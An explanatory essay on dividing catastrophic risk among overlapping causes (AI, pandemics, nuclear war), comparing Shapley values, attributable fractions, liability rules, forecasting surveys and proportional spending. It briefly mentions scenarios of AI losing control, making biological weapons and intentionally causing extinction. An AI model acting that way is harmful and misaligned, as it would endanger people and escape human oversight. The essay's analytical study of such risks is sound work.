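Chin's 2025 paper covers six kinds of catastrophe. Only two involve losing control of AI, and the other four are attacks with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, environmental damage and international conflict. Chin classes all six as AI risks, including some in which AI does very little. For environmental damage, the hazard is data centres that use a lot of energy. For international conflict, it is an unstable world in which countries are racing to develop AI, and Chin writes that any event could set off the war.

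This is reasonable in a paper about managing risks from AI, because it traces each disaster back to steps where someone could intervene. For the war, Chin thinks the useful steps lie mainly in diplomacy, and that little can be done when building or using AI. But someone who added this kind of AI risk to separate estimates for climate change, war and pandemics would count many disasters twice.

The six categories can also overlap. Chin gives the example of an AI race that ends with an authoritarian regime using AI to attack an autonomous weapons system, which is both a geopolitical risk and a cyber risk. In Chin's example of a sudden loss of control, the AI system makes biological weapons, so people could be killed in the same way as in a human attack. The false warning in the war case has no obvious category, because it is neither a deliberate attack nor a side effect of an AI race. Chin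 says the list isn't meant to be complete. The paper gives no probabilities, so it doesn't itself count any risk twice.

One informal model puts numbers on a similar division. If AI able to do all economically valuable mental work exists by 2070, the model gives a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control and a 6.0% chance of one from other AI-related causes, including pandemics and nuclear wars that AI makes more likely. A disaster involving both a misaligned system and a nuclear war counts as loss of control, so the two figures can be added. The 6.0% still overlaps with separate forecasts of pandemics and nuclear war.

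### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it as a way to divide what a group earns by working together. To use it here, start with a world that has none of the three causes and add them one at a time. Each cause gets the risk that appears when it arrives. Since the result depends on the order, repeat this for every order and take the average. In symbols, if *v*(*S*) is the risk when only the causes in the set *S* are present, then

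share of cause *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* is the set of causes that came before *i*. Suppose pathogens come first. They bring 1 percentage point of risk, from the pandemics that need no AI. Adding AI brings 6 more, 4 from takeovers and 2 from AI-assisted pandemics. Adding nuclear weapons brings the last 3. The six possible orders give:

| Order | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
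|---|---|---|---|
| AI, pathogens, weapons | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| AI, weapons, pathogens | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pathogens, AI, weapons | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Pathogens, weapons, AI | 7.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weapons, AI, pathogens | 5.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Weapons, pathogens, AI | 7.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average | 5.75 | 2 | 2.25 |

When every shared case needs exactly two causes, giving each cause half of the shared risk produces the same answer more quickly. AI then gets 4 + 1 + 0.75 = 5.75 points.

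Epidemiologists also divide shared risk by removing the risk factors in every possible order and averaging the results. *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* (Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke, 2009) applied this and other methods to American data on heart disease.

The method can also include AI in the institutions case. In the earlier example, the risk of collapse per decade was 0.2% with sound institutions and 1.2% with weakened ones, and there was no risk without a shock such as a failed harvest. The shock contributes 0.2 percentage points if it comes first and 1.2 if it comes second, an average of 0.7. The weakening contributes nothing if it comes first and 1 point if it comes second, an average of 0.5.

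### The case for using it to share credit

The forecaster Nuño Sempere recommends Shapley values for charities that want to know how much good they have done. Sempere (2019) points out in *Shapley values* that the but-for test can give people too much credit or too little. If either Newton or Leibniz had never lived, the other would still have invented calculus, so by that test neither deserves any credit. The Shapley value gives them half each. Sempere shows that the same problem arises with harm. If ten people each copy and release a dangerous AI model, and the first release does all the damage, none of the ten made a difference on their own. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the damage. It would also divide the extra percentage point of pandemic risk equally among the five companies with interchangeable chatbots, giving each 0.2 points.

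The mathematical argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only method that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, causes that play identical parts get equal shares, a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing, and if two separate problems are combined, each cause's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

These conditions are attractive when people have worked together and want to divide the credit. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value indisputably correct for thinking about cooperation. *Shapley values an introductory example* says that no way of assigning credit is mathematically correct, though the Shapley value has sensible properties. The second view seems closer to the truth, because the conditions themselves are a choice. The facts don't require us to assign a murderer and a chatbot equal shares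 of a pandemic just because both were necessary for it.

### What the grouping changes

Sempere acknowledges that each participant's share depends on how one groups the people involved. In one example, an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity raises this to 35% by sending reminders. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as a single participant, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

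The same thing happens with the thousand futures. Suppose we count great-power rivalry as a separate necessary cause of every nuclear war. The AI-assisted wars then have three necessary causes, so AI's share of them falls from half to a third, and its total falls from 5.75% to 5.5%.

Dividing AI itself can have a larger effect. Suppose any one of five companies' chatbots could have given the help that the AI-assisted pandemics needed. Pathogens are then credited with these pandemics in every order where at least one chatbot comes before them, which is five sixths of the orders. Their share of the 2 points rises from 1 to about 1.67, and the companies together get about 0.33. A government could therefore cut the AI industry's share of the blame by breaking one company into five, without preventing any pandemics. But if the pandemics needed two AI companies that each supplied a different part,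 such as the model and the chips, dividing AI would raise its combined share from a half to two thirds.

The amount of information needed also grows quickly with the number of causes. Three causes can be present or absent in eight combinations, and ten causes in 1,024. Each combination requires its own forecast, such as one for a world with advanced AI but no nuclear weapons.

### Why a share of the credit is a poor guide to action

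Sempere argues that people should try to maximize their Shapley values. For example, twenty people could each do a small project worth 10, or work together on a large one that is worth 100 and needs all of them. The large project would be worth nothing if any one of them left, so each participant has a but-for impact of 100. People who maximize their but-for impact therefore all join it and produce 100 in total, when the small projects would have produced 200. The Shapley value credits each participant in the large project with only 5, so people who maximize it all choose the small projects.

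But suppose nineteen people have already committed themselves to the large project and can't withdraw. The twentieth person's Shapley value is still only 5 for joining and 10 for leaving, so choosing by Shapley value means leaving, which saves 10 instead of 100. In both versions, it is better to compare the outcomes of the choices actually available. Twenty people who can decide together should compare 200 with 100, and a person who decides last should compare 10 with 100.

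The difference matters even more if AI reduces some risks. In the earlier example, where AI halved a 10% risk but added 3% of its own, AI contributes 3 percentage points if it is counted first and −2 if it is counted after the other hazards. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.5 points. Removing AI would raise the total risk from 8% to 10%, even though the positive Shapley value makes AI look like a small risk worth removing.

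Machine learning researchers have run into a similar problem with Shapley values, which they often use to explain a model's output by dividing it among its inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds that the mathematical problem these values solve doesn't match what people use them for, and advises against them except in narrow settings.

### What each intervention would remove

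The last rule is to leave the risk undivided and report how much removing each hazard would reduce it. Removing AI's whole contribution would prevent 7.5 points of risk, and removing either of the other hazards would prevent 3. Removing both AI and dangerous pathogens would prevent 8.5 points, not 10.5, because the 2 points from AI-assisted pandemics can be prevented only once.

*Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* describes the measure public-health researchers use for this. The sequential attributable fraction is the further reduction from removing one more factor after others have been removed. Once AI is removed, removing pathogens too reduces the risk by a further 8.5 − 7.5 = 1 point. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* defines such measures using a hypothetical intervention that changes a risk factor, much like the button Ord imagines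 pressing.

The same method works for real policies, which reduce a hazard without eliminating it. Suppose better safeguards on chatbots would prevent 80% of AI-assisted pandemics, and checks on orders for genetic material would prevent half of all pandemics. Alone, the safeguards would reduce the risk by 1.6 points and the checks by 1.5. If they work independently, together they would reduce it by 2.3 points, less than the 3.1 we get by adding the two figures. A government choosing between them needs the separate figures, while one that has already passed the law on genetic material needs to know that adding the safeguards would reduce the risk by a further 0.8 points.

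This rule works for setting priorities but not for calculating totals, since the figures in the table add up to 13.5%. It also lets people avoid responsibility, as the five companies with interchangeable chatbots could.

### Responsibility doesn't have to add up to 100%

When several people cause one injury, courts can assign liability in two ways. *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* explains that under joint and several liability, the victim can claim the entire loss from any one of the people responsible, and that person can then seek a contribution from the others. Under proportionate liability, each person pays only for their own share, so the victim has to pursue all of them to recover the full loss.

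Suppose a court finds an AI developer 20% responsible for a pandemic and the attackers 80% responsible, and the attackers have no money. Under joint and several liability, the developer could have to pay all the damages. Under proportionate liability, it would pay 20% and the victims would bear the rest. Choosing between these rules is mainly a decision about who should bear the loss when someone can't pay, and calculating causal shares can't settle that.

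A court that wanted to assign shares might start with the Shapley value, since it gives each of the five companies more than zero. The court would then have to adjust for things the calculation leaves out, such as what each company knew and whether it had ignored warnings. Blame for a crime doesn't have to be divided into shares. For example, two people who plan a murder together are each fully guilty of it.

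### Questions that keep cases apart

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by asking better questions at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues did so with their mutually exclusive outcomes. The worried and sceptical participants gave probabilities by 2100 for eleven outcomes, three of which involved extinction:

| Outcome | Worried group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Humans intentionally use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
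| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |

This breakdown gives a funder information that a single figure for AI would hide. The worried group thought AI deliberately causing extinction was 24 times as likely as people deliberately using AI to cause it. The sceptics thought all three probabilities were tiny and fairly close together.

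The separation holds only within the survey, though. The outcomes concern "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. If a much weaker chatbot helped attackers cause extinction, that would presumably go under "Other". Participants also had to assume that nothing except AI caused extinction first, so adding their answers to a forecast of extinction from nuclear war would overstate the total.

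The main question in the same project used a much broader definition. AI would count as causing an existential catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed the event would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. This is a but-for test with a fixed baseline, so it includes the shared cases. One sceptic, discussing a related question with the same test, thought it would count a new virus made with AI, or a nuclear war that followed an AI-driven shift in power. They found it hard to think of any disaster on that scale, except an asteroid, that wouldn't involve AI in a major way. If AI becomes part of everything people do, a but-for definition could eventually count nearly every human-made catastrophe as an AI catastrophe.

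Paired conditional forecasts are another way to find the overlap. The forecaster gives the probability of a catastrophe if some event happens and if it doesn't, along with the probability of the event. The median worried participant in the project put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, but at 40% if at least two major powers had officially been at war for a year or more by 2030. The median chance of such a war was 11.5%. If one person held all these views, the chance of an AI catastrophe without the war would have to be about 23%, since

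11.5% × 40% + 88.5% × 23% ≈ 25%

About 4.6 of the 25 points would then come from futures that also include a great-power war. Someone adding this forecast to one for great-power war would know that those 4.6 points might be counted twice.

Researchers can also use the pairs to catch mistakes. If someone gives a catastrophe a 1% chance overall, but a 50% chance after an event that is 10% likely, the answers contradict each other, because the event alone implies a risk of at least 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of answers and dropped 13 as contradictory or implausible.

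As with the forecasts about the virology test, the gap between the two conditional forecasts doesn't show how much a war would raise the risk from AI. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants treated the event partly as evidence about what else had happened. In their example, a forecaster who learned in 2030 that AI regulations had passed might become more worried, even if the regulations made AI safer. A question about the war's effect would have to describe an intervention, such as a treaty that prevented the war.

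### Spending in proportion to risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that if we have no idea which risks are easier to reduce, the world should divide its spending among them in proportion to how much each contributes to the total. Ord credits the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt and doesn't prove it. When risks overlap, a contribution could mean several different things. With $100 million to spend on the thousand futures, the principle gives:

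| How contributions are measured | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| By final mechanism | $40 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| By starting point | $75 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| By Shapley value | $57.5 million | $20 million | $22.5 million |
| By risk removed, scaled to fit the budget | $55.6 million | $22.2 million | $22.2 million |

AI's budget almost doubles between the first two rows, although the futures are the same. To choose between the rows, we need a reason to spend in proportion to risk. One possible reason is that each doubling of the money spent on a problem might remove the same fraction of the risk it addresses. If *r* is the risk that a line of work addresses and *x* is the money spent on it, another dollar then reduces risk by an amount proportional to *r*/*x*. The best budget makes *r*/*x* equal for every line of work, since otherwise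 moving a dollar from one to another would reduce the total risk. So *x* must be proportional to *r*.

On this reasoning, *r* should be all the risk the work could reduce, including the shared cases. Defences against pathogens address 3 points of risk, whether or not AI is involved, and work on AI addresses 7.5. That supports the last row of the table. Dividing the shared cases first would underfund both kinds of work compared with work on risks that have only one cause.

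The argument holds only while each programme removes a small part of the risk. If chatbot safeguards succeeded completely, defences against pathogens would address 1 point instead of 3, and should then get a smaller share of the budget. The argument also depends on how we divide the work. If vaccines and protective masks count as separate lines of work that each address 3 points, together they get twice as much money as a single line would. That is justified if money spent on vaccines doesn't make the next dollar for masks less useful, but not if the two are close substitutes.

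Ord's condition about ease is probably the larger problem. Funders often know something about which work is likely to succeed, and a cheap policy that removes half of a 2-point risk is a better use of money than an expensive one that removes a hundredth of a 7.5-point risk.
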